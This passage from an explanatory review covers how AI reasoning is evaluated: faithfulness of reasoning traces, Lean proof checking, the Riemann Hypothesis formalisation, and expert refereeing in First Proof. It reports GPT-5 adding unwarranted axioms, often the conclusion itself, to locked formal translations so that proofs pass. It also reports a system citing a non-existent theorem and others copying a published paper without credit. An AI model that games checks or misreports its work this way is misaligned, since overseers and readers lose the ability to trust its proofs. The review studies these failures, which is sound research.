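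Few real problems have only one route to the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that reviews these methods, notes that this kind of ground truth remains tied to particular tasks. A model that writes out every move through a directed graph may still omit important parts of its reasoning when it gives medical advice.

### Looking inside the model

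The third approach examines the computation directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths from a prompt to an answer, one that goes through the trace and one that bypasses it. It measures, among other things, how sensitive the answer is to the words of the prompt compared with those of the trace. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) recommends causal tests such as activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the answer changes. These methods assume that their measurements capture the part of the computation that matters.

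Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether wrong reasoning steps can be detected from the computation behind them. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and replaced one component in each layer with a transcoder, a substitute that does nearly the same job using a few interpretable features at a time. For each written step, they mapped which features influenced which others, and how strongly. They summarised each map with statistics, such as the number of active features, and trained a classifier to use these to predict whether the step was correct.

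The table gives the chance, in percent, that each method rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50. The comparison methods used the model's output probabilities or simpler summaries of its internal state.

| Task | Computational graph | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 76.5 |
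| GSM8K word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors. Zhao and colleagues also corrected some faulty steps by altering individual features, which suggests that those features helped cause the mistakes. But the patterns differed between tasks, and the method is far from usable as a checker. In the true/false task, only 20 in every 10,000 steps were wrong, and catching 19 of those 20 would mean also flagging about 7,900 correct steps. The method also takes a lot of computation and requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers lack for most frontier models.

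The study predicts correctness, not faithfulness. It still checks its predictions against step labels, which come from a program for the two artificial tasks and from a larger Llama model, with partial human review, for GSM8K. A model could write a correct step that describes one method while its network used another, and the classifier is not trained to flag the mismatch. Detecting it would require comparing the features with the method described in the text.

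It is hard to check whether an internal measure of faithfulness is right. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava edit the model to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and test the measures on them. Researchers then know which explanation is faithful, provided the edit changed the model's computation as intended.

### Whether to score both

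*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should score traces for validity and faithfulness. It defines reasoning as a search in which each step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps found. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, which isn't enough for a search of arbitrary length. Writing down intermediate results and reading them back removes that limit, so on hard problems the trace can be part of the computation. A final answer alone doesn't show whether the model searched for it or remembered it.

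Some researchers accept that traces can be unfaithful, but treat this as something to measure and improve, not as a reason to ignore traces. They test a trace by changing a step that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes. If "3t = 60" is replaced with "5t = 60", a model that relies on the line should answer 12. A model that still answers 20 may not have used the line, or it may have detected and corrected the mistake, as a good reasoner would, so the test is harder to interpret for strong models.

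The argument about search also shows only that a model needs to write some steps to solve a hard problem. It doesn't show that the model uses each sentence the way a reader would expect. Puduppully and colleagues' small models, for instance, answered many short problems correctly despite writing invalid traces.

One can object that faithfulness is irrelevant to the quality of reasoning, because an argument can be judged without knowing what produced it. Mathematicians often guess a result before they can prove it, and a referee checks the proof without asking how they found the result. If a model copies 20 from a note and then writes correct algebra, the algebra still proves that Jeff has 20 trucks. Nwadike and colleagues regard validity as the property that most directly supports claims about reasoning ability.

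The objection is right about arguments and largely right about abilities too. A model that writes valid solutions to thousands of new problems, with no hints in the prompts, can evidently construct valid arguments, whatever happens inside it. An evaluator who suspects that the model copied an answer from a note in the prompt can remove the note and ask again.

The objection fails when the claim is about why the model gave a particular answer. One of Gema and colleagues' scenarios is a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Suppose a model finds a user's political views in her emails, recommends voting against the plan to suit those views, and supports the recommendation with a valid argument about housing costs. She might reasonably expect the recommendation to change if housing became cheaper, but it wouldn't, because the model based it on her views.

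## Formal logic and machine-checked proofs

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed axioms by fixed rules. It applies the same test whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. But someone first has to translate the claim into a formal language, and the checker can't check whether that translation is right.

### How Lean checks a proof

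Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, is both a programming language and a proof checker. Its users share a library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the right type, much as an ordinary compiler checks that a program doesn't add a number to a word.

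The earlier argument that bicycles have engines, because all vehicles do, makes a very short example.

```
theorem bicycle (Thing : Type) (Vehicle HasEngine : Thing → Prop) (b : Thing)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Vehicle x → HasEngine x)
    (h2 : Vehicle b) :
    HasEngine b :=
  h1 b h2
```

Everything before ":=" is the formal statement. The first line introduces some things, two properties a thing can have, and one particular thing, b, the bicycle. Premise h1 is that every vehicle has an engine, and premise h2 is that b is a vehicle. The conclusion is that b has an engine.

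The last line, "h1 b h2", is the proof term. The kernel, which is the small part of Lean that does the checking, works through it as follows:

1. Applying h1 to b gives "if b is a vehicle, then b has an engine".
2. Applying that to h2 gives a proof that b has an engine.
3. This is the stated conclusion, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the last line were just "h2", the kernel would reject it, because h2 proves that b is a vehicle, not that b has an engine. Lean accepts the original proof despite its false premise about vehicles because it checks only validity, so the user must check soundness.

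For longer proofs, people and models mostly write tactics, commands that build the proof term for them. For example, the command "omega" proves that t = 20 from the premises c = 2t and t + c = 60. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes how a large program called the elaborator translates what the author wrote into a minimal language, and the kernel then checks the result step by step. A bug in "omega" could produce a bad proof term, but the kernel should reject it, so nobody has to trust the tactic or the language model that wrote the proof.

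### What a user still has to trust

A user has to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the formal statement itself.

The kernel is software, and Lean has had bugs. The usual safeguard, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is to check the same proof with kernels written in different programming languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, adds that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that running either one alone would miss. Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests kernels, includes some written in Rust, Haskell and the typesetting language TeX.

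Independent kernels don't help if code in a project tampers with the software around them. *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), which gives instructions for checking one Lean project, warns that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in the project can spoil the verification. A cautious reviewer therefore exports the finished proof as plain data and checks it elsewhere.

Lean has three standard axioms. Roughly, they are that two statements which imply each other are equal, that one can pick an element from anything non-empty, and that equivalent objects can be treated as one. Authors can add their own axioms, and can prove any statement immediately by adding it as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so these additions are easy to find. The list also shows any use of "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof.

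Definitions are harder to check. Mathlib defines division by zero to give zero, so "1 ÷ 0 = 0" is a theorem. Mathematicians who use Lean know this and work around it. A wrong definition can also make a theorem worthless, because Lean will check a theorem about a placeholder just as it checks one about the real function. In May 2025, González (*MENTA v6*, 2025) announced on a Lean forum a "full" formalisation, with no missing proofs, of a statement equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Five minutes later, another user quoted a comment in the code that described the zeta function, the subject of the conjecture, as a stub.

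Even with good definitions, the formal statement may differ from the claim that people care about. For example, a Lean file of open problems in number theory from the American Institute of Mathematics includes the conjecture that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function are simple, but the Lean version covers all the zeros. A comment explains that the result for the trivial zeros is classical, so the difference is harmless, but recognizing this takes mathematical knowledge.

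### Labels by construction

Some logic benchmarks avoid translating English into logic by starting with logic and generating the English from it. A program picks facts and rules, applies the rules until nothing new follows, records which statements it has derived, and then turns everything into English. Tafjord and colleagues' puzzle about Erin, Charlie and Dave was made this way. The program computes that Charlie is quiet, so no annotator has to decide, although someone did have to choose between the open-world and closed-world readings.

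A solver can do the same job as a proof checker, but it searches for a proof itself instead of examining one that someone supplies. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a benchmark called ProverQA, which combines varied wording from a language model with labels from the solver Prover9.

These labels are correct as long as the English matches the formulas. Templates keep the two close together but make the problems stilted and repetitive. A language model writes more naturally but is more likely to change the meaning. Brunello and colleagues' audit also found mismatches in FOLIO.

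### Checking the steps

A Lean proof that Jeff has 20 trucks shows only that the answer is correct, so it can't be used to distinguish the valid trace from the one whose errors cancel out.

Chen and colleagues check the steps as well. Their model writes each step in ordinary language and adds a structured record of the step's conclusion in formal notation, the rule it used and the earlier steps it depends on. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows from those earlier steps. In training, a response earns a reward of 1 only if the answer is correct and every step passes. A response with a correct answer but an unverified step earns 0.3. On the slip trace, this method would reject only t + 2t = 4t, as annotators do when they judge each step given the earlier ones.

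The solver checks only the formal record. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this record may not cover everything in the written reasoning, so a trace can receive the full reward even if its prose contains faulty reasoning. They used another language model to estimate how often the whole trace was sound.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, avoid the mismatch by never using ordinary language for the problem or the proof. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks that involve writing, checking and completing proofs. Most use a simple notation that a short prompt can fully explain, so a model doesn't need to know Lean. The problems are abstract, so a model can't rely on remembered facts. The table compares three models from 2025 on ordinary competition mathematics, scored by final answer, and on ProofGrid's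 simplest proof-writing task.

| Model | MATH 500, final answers | ProofGrid, simple proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same score on answers, but their scores on proofs were 45 points apart. The newest models in the study do well on several basic tasks, but the hardest tasks remain far from solved.

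A strict proof checker rejects a proof at the first departure from the notation, however trivial. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built a more tolerant checker that ignores minor deviations and reports the first substantive error. Strict and tolerant scores differ because strong models were often much better at planning a proof than at executing it accurately. If a model splits a claim into two cases, proves both correctly and then misspells the name of the rule that combines them, a strict checker gives the proof a zero, the same score as a proof with no workable plan.

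Establishing a theorem requires the strict standard, because a checker that tolerates some errors might accept one that invalidates the proof. The tolerant score seems better for measuring reasoning, although someone had to decide which deviations are minor. It still counts real mistakes as errors. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write proofs containing an invalid inference that the same models reject when given it on its own.

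### When the translation is wrong

Suppose that only trucks go on Jeff's top shelf, and that his fire engine is a truck. It doesn't follow that the fire engine is on the top shelf, and in fact it is in the garden. The first premise should be translated as h1 below, but a careless translator might reverse the arrow.

| | Correct translation | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | ∀ x, OnTopShelf x → Truck x | ∀ x, Truck x → OnTopShelf x |
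| h2 | Truck f | Truck f |
| Is "OnTopShelf f" provable? | No | Yes, by "h1 f h2" |

With the arrow reversed, the premises have the same form as those in the bicycle argument, so the same short proof works. The kernel correctly accepts it because the conclusion follows from the mistranslated premise. Someone who reads only "proof accepted" would wrongly conclude that the toy is on the shelf, when it is in the garden.

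A model that writes both the translation and the proof could take advantage of this, on purpose or not. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for such cases in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 using 303 logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from the Multi-LogiEval benchmark. The model had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation. If it could prove neither, it was supposed to answer Uncertain.

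In the one-pass version, the model wrote the translation and the proof together. In the two-stage version, it first wrote the axioms and the theorem, which Kim and colleagues locked, and then had to write a proof. They ran each version three times. They also tried to provoke bad behaviour in the one-pass version by telling the model which answer to prove, right or wrong, and sometimes hinting that a literal translation might not be enough.

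Kim and colleagues found little sign of systematic gaming in the one-pass runs. When told to prove something that didn't follow, the models mostly reported failure. Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers used to classify 124 wrong answers from these runs, judged the translation unfaithful in only 29. The share was 35% with the hint and 16% without it, but these percentages are based on only 17 and 12 unfaithful translations.

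A valid proof from a faithful translation can't give a wrong answer, so for the other 95 wrong answers, either the benchmark was at fault or the judge missed a mistranslation. There is evidence of both. In some FOLIO problems, a model proved both the conclusion and its negation, and the judge traced eight of these problems to errors in the dataset, including seven with contradictory premises. DeepSeek-R1 also once translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed it.

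Separating the two stages made things worse. The table gives the results for FOLIO, where three runs make 609 attempts per model.

| | GPT-5, one pass | GPT-5, two stages | DeepSeek-R1, one pass | DeepSeek-R1, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 70% | 87% | 76% |
| True/False answers that were right | 94% | 71% | 94% | 78% |
| Wrong True/False answers | 21 | 111 | 20 | 72 |
| Attempts that added an axiom to the locked translation | – | 73 | – | 0 |

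Across both benchmarks, GPT-5 added an axiom in 107 of 909 attempts, or 12%. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these because the problems were faulty. In 59 of the remaining 105, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 17 added common knowledge that the premises left out, 13 added a claim based on neither the premises nor common knowledge, and 12 created a contradiction. The judge classed two of the last four as other kinds of error and two as faithful. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after earlier attempts at a proof had failed.

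DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked translation. Its errors were in the translation, so comparing the two stages couldn't reveal them. In one problem, a premise placed a victory at a location and the conclusion placed it at an event. The conclusion follows only with an extra rule that someone who wins at the place where an event is held wins at the event. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", then used that reading and answered True. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly and couldn't prove the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered Uncertain, apparently because it had identified the axiom as illegitimate.

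The 12% is the rate at which GPT-5 tampered with a finished translation. It doesn't show how often the models mistranslate, because the researchers looked mainly at answers that showed a warning sign. The results also don't carry over directly to mathematics, because each logic puzzle needs its own new vocabulary, as Kim and colleagues point out, whereas a mathematician can take the definition of a prime number from Mathlib. For mathematics, individual failures such as González's are easier to find than error rates. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may translate better.

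### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, instead of a conventional paper. The written-out argument would be far too long for anyone to check.

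According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certification.

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed the questions to ask about any such proof, according to Xataka. They were whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The last question matters more for proofs by AI than for proofs by people, because a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find a bug instead of a proof.

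Programs can answer all but the first of these questions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports his own checks. Every file compiled, and the five main theorems, which include a generalisation of the hypothesis, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file, and nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems need. The Lean and Mathlib communities also used two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The communities ran the checks on an inert export to guard against malicious code.

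The formal statement needed human judgement, and most of that work was done before the proof existed. Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how they formalised the zeta function and stated the hypothesis. A journal accepted their paper in June 2025, about 17 months before the announcement, so nobody wrote the statement to suit this proof. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* adds that specialists had reviewed it.

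Others have since rechecked the statement. Rubinstein published an explanation of why the five Lean theorems express the hypothesis and its generalisation. Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). This tests the definitions well, because the equivalences would probably not hold if the zeta function were defined incorrectly.

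On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accepted it.

Mathematicians have made less progress in understanding the proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered assumptions and proves none of them outright. Holtz's short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), posted on December 2, leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. Readers who want the complete argument still have to rely on the Lean code.

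The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The listing follows from these rules and casts no doubt on the checks. An undetected error seems very unlikely because the statement predates the proof and several kernels agree, even though nobody has read the proof from beginning to end.

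### OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026. It withdrew three the next day, according to The Indian Express. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI's repository lists the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts (42%) as formalised in Lean.

Readers have to check the written arguments for the other 419 or take them on trust. A kernel catches mistakes such as sign errors, which a tired reader can miss. The withdrawals don't give an error rate for the collection, because they reflect only the errors people found within a day.

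Formalising a paper's main result doesn't necessarily verify the manuscript. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar questions. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had formalised its results in Lean. The Indian Express reported that a later preprint argued that the formal proof did not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper.

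If that criticism is right, its importance depends on whether the mismatch is in the proof or in the statement. A Lean proof of the correct statement establishes the theorem, even if the paper argues for it in a completely different way. But it doesn't show that the paper's argument works, so a mathematician who uses a step from the paper could be repeating a mistake. If the formal statement differs from the paper's claim, the Lean proof doesn't establish the theorem.

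### How much reasoning can be formalised

Until recently, very little mathematics had been formalised. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes a 1979 paper by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who wrote that for almost all theorems no formal deduction "ever took place or ever will". Hartnett reports in *The Effort to Build the Mathematical Library of the Future* that in 2020 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, estimated the formalised share of mathematics at "way less than one-thousandth of one percent". Formalisation was rare because it took so much work. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof still took days or weeks in 2025, even when Lean already had all the concepts.

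Defenders of formal checking can reply that the share is growing quickly. Bernstein's own case studies support the view that it is often practical for authors to include checked proofs with their papers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that researchers can reuse what others have added to the library, so each project makes later ones easier.

AI has made formalising proofs much faster. Thomas Hales needed about 20 person-years to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of the existing proof. The Indian Express reports that Hales now calls automatic formalisation "a practical reality".

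The method also works outside pure mathematics. De Moura told The Peterman Post that Lean can verify anything a programmer cares about, as long as it can be expressed mathematically. For instance, a programmer can prove that a program never looks for an eleventh item in a list of ten. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes AI systems that prove the correctness of cryptographic code in production use. The kernel checks every proof, but the result also depends on the tools that translate the code into Lean and on the specification of what the code should do.

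So the reply is convincing for mathematics and for software with a clear specification, but weaker for most other reasoning, where labour isn't the main obstacle. Even the list of number theory problems has entries marked "not formalized". For one of them, the goal is a fast factoring algorithm "or at least progress" towards one, which is hard to state as a theorem.

Everyday inferences are harder still. One example is the girl who is holding her teddy bear while riding a pony. To prove in Lean that the bear isn't attacking anyone, a formaliser would have to add a premise, such as that teddy bears never attack, which makes the proof trivial. The premise is common knowledge that the original sentence leaves out, like the 17 such axioms that GPT-5 added to its locked translations. Whether the inference is good depends on whether it is reasonable to assume the premise, which the kernel doesn't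 check.

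## Expert judgement of proofs and arguments

When nobody has formalised an argument, or nobody could, evaluators usually ask experts to judge it. A mathematician who referees a proof is trying to find out whether it works, which doesn't depend on her opinion, whereas a philosopher who rates an objection to a moral theory has no fact that anyone can look up to check her rating. Experts can agree in both cases, but their agreement is stronger evidence for proofs, because a referee who spots an error can often show it to the others.

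### First Proof's first round

In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not yet published. In February 2026, the organisers posted a first batch of ten problems, gave everyone a week to try them and then released the human solutions. Mathematicians discussed the AI solutions on a message board, but nobody graded them formally. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much mathematicians had helped.

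The companies that took part therefore announced their own results. After consulting experts, OpenAI said that six of its solutions had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026), Google's report on its own system, counts a solution as correct if it is publishable after minor revisions. Google's researchers ran two agents and acknowledge using their own expertise to pick a preferred solution to each problem. The two companies' claims are hard to compare because the companies shared no standard or referees.

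### Thirty referees and four grades

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter test. The organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and check the models' work.

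Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days in June to grade the results. Two or three of them read each solution. The organisers had replaced the systems' names with those of animals, so the referees didn't know which system had written what. Referees could ask one another to clarify points of mathematics but had to make their own judgements. They chose from four grades:

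- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreement is about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors, which are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but repairing a flaw would take significant effort.
- Reject: the strategy isn't clearly salvageable.

Only the top two grades counted as passes, so the boundary between minor and major revisions mattered most. A referee who was unsure had to ask whether she would trust another specialist to fix the error without her checking the result. If so, the solution needed only minor revisions. A correct and comprehensible solution couldn't receive a lower grade than that, however bad its writing or citations. The editors then read the referees' reports and agreed on a single grade.

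| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. Technical faults lowered two systems' scores. ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and the organisers thought it could plausibly have earned the top grade otherwise. The Momus team reported that timeouts had corrupted its run.

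Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits ProofCouncil with six or seven correct answers and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five. The counts are ranges because the pass mark depended on what counts as a minor revision, and some answers were borderline.

### How often the referees disagreed

The editors' summaries describe a clear split between grades for only two of the 39 solutions. For the first, one referee recommended minor revisions and the other considered the solution essentially flawless. For the second, the referees debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. Neither split affected whether the solution passed. The summaries don't give every referee's grade, so there may have been more disagreements.

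Even so, this percentage reflects better agreement than it would for the steps of a competent model's trace, because nearly all of those steps are correct. Here 17 of 39 solutions passed, so two referees who passed solutions at random at that rate would agree on pass or fail only about 51% of the time.

The conditions made agreement easier, though. The referees could discuss the mathematics, whereas Artstein's criteria for reliability require them to work separately. They also compared the solutions with the human proofs, so they knew of an argument that worked. They rejected two of Momus's solutions at least partly because the intended conclusion was false, and someone refereeing a paper on an unsolved problem can't use that shortcut.

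The specialists also refereed for only two days, whereas Scientific American notes that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Errors can survive a first reading by excellent mathematicians. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to great applause in 1993, but a reviewer later found a significant flaw that took him another year to fix, according to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*. Two days of specialist refereeing is good evidence that a solution is correct, but weaker evidence than a formal proof whose statement someone has checked.

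### The errors they found

Many of the AI solutions covered the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but gave too little detail on the hardest step. Some asserted that the key claim followed from "standard arguments", and others cited papers that don't contain it.

The clearest example is ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT. It cited a theorem from one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was easy. All three referees noticed the false citation.

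ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made a subtler error on a problem that asked whether a random process can have more than one invariant distribution, meaning a distribution that stays the same as the process runs. It cited a result as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one. Covering the exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. The editors note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this mistake. ProofCouncil solved the same problem differently from the human proof, and all three referees considered its solution essentially flawless.

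Other faults were easier to demonstrate. Momus began another attempt at Guth's problem with two inequalities about the sizes of shapes. One referee pointed out that if every length is multiplied by c, the left side of each inequality is multiplied by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so neither can hold at every size. In a probability problem, the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to a lemma that the UCLA solution depended on. Anyone with enough mathematics can check such findings, including a referee who first thought the solution correct, so the experts' authority matters less once they have found the error.

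The same probability problem also required a different kind of judgement. Some non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is kept with probability p, independently of the others. The problem is to find every p for which the kept weights add up to at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The complete answer isn't known. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved that this holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that result, but proved that it holds when p is 1/k for any positive whole number k, or 2/k for any whole number k of at least 6. It also showed that the claim fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2.

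All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the solution passed. Although each of ProofCouncil's claims is either true or false, the referees had to use judgement to decide whether the claims together made a good enough answer, so a stricter panel could have failed the solution without finding any errors.

### Fluent writing

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to be recognisable because they also wrote badly and emphasised the wrong things. He said "AI has broken that signal" and warned that people may accept incorrect arguments because they look rigorous.

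Two of the June solutions illustrate his point, since a reader who judged them by their prose would have ranked them in the wrong order. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a combinatorics problem was generally clear but omitted its most crucial step, and the referees rejected it. The UCLA harness's solution to a topology problem was far too long and relied on "admissible" without defining it. One referee considered it the worst written of the four solutions to that problem, but it was correct and passed.

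Misplaced emphasis still seems to help reveal some flawed solutions, such as those that explain the easy steps at length and skip the hard one. But readers can notice this only if they know which step is hard. This may be why Sun and colleagues' graders, who weren't specialists, did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step.

### Penalties for wrong proofs

First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch on October 14. Thirty reviewers graded five systems on ten new problems, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that blank submissions and results that the system acknowledged were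 partial scored 0 for correctness.

The penalty is meant to discourage systems from wasting referees' time. Suppose that a correct proof earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. A system whose proof has probability q of being correct can then expect

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1,

which is better than the 0 for a blank only if q is above one half. Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5, left five problems blank and got three of the other five right. ProofCouncil got nine right, GPT-6 Astra seven, an academic harness called MerLean four, and Humanize, built on the freely downloadable model Kimi K3, none.

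ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model both did better than in June, but *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches because the problems and the scoring both changed. The new scoring has the clear advantage of rating correctness, citations and exposition separately. In June, several systems received a passing grade on a geometry problem for solutions that closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, without crediting him. That grade, minor revisions, was the same one a solution with a small mathematical error would have received. The separate scores show that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and that a third of ProofCouncil's had a negative average for exposition.

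### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Many questions have no known solution, published or unpublished. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if there is no realistic way to find out the answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. One example is whether humans have free will. They claim that arguments about such questions are easier to judge than the conclusions, especially when the judge can see what each argument responds to.

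Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever produces the most total welfare, and Bob objects that it fails when welfare is infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice hasn't considered infinite cases, but nearly irrelevant if she has said that her theory covers only finite ones. A utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism could agree on both of these judgements.

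Cooper and colleagues also point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet people on both sides often regard the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This supports only part of the thesis, because a rater has to estimate how much an objection weakens its target, and two philosophers can disagree about that while agreeing that the objection is important.

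Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The 2025 paper describes an earlier release with 442 positions and 951 critiques, about half of them written by models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings as of August 2026.

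Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Meaning of a score of 1 |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false. |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks. |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true. |
| Clarity | A reader who makes an effort can tell exactly what the critique is arguing. |
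| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument. |
| Single issue | The critique sticks to one point. |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality. |

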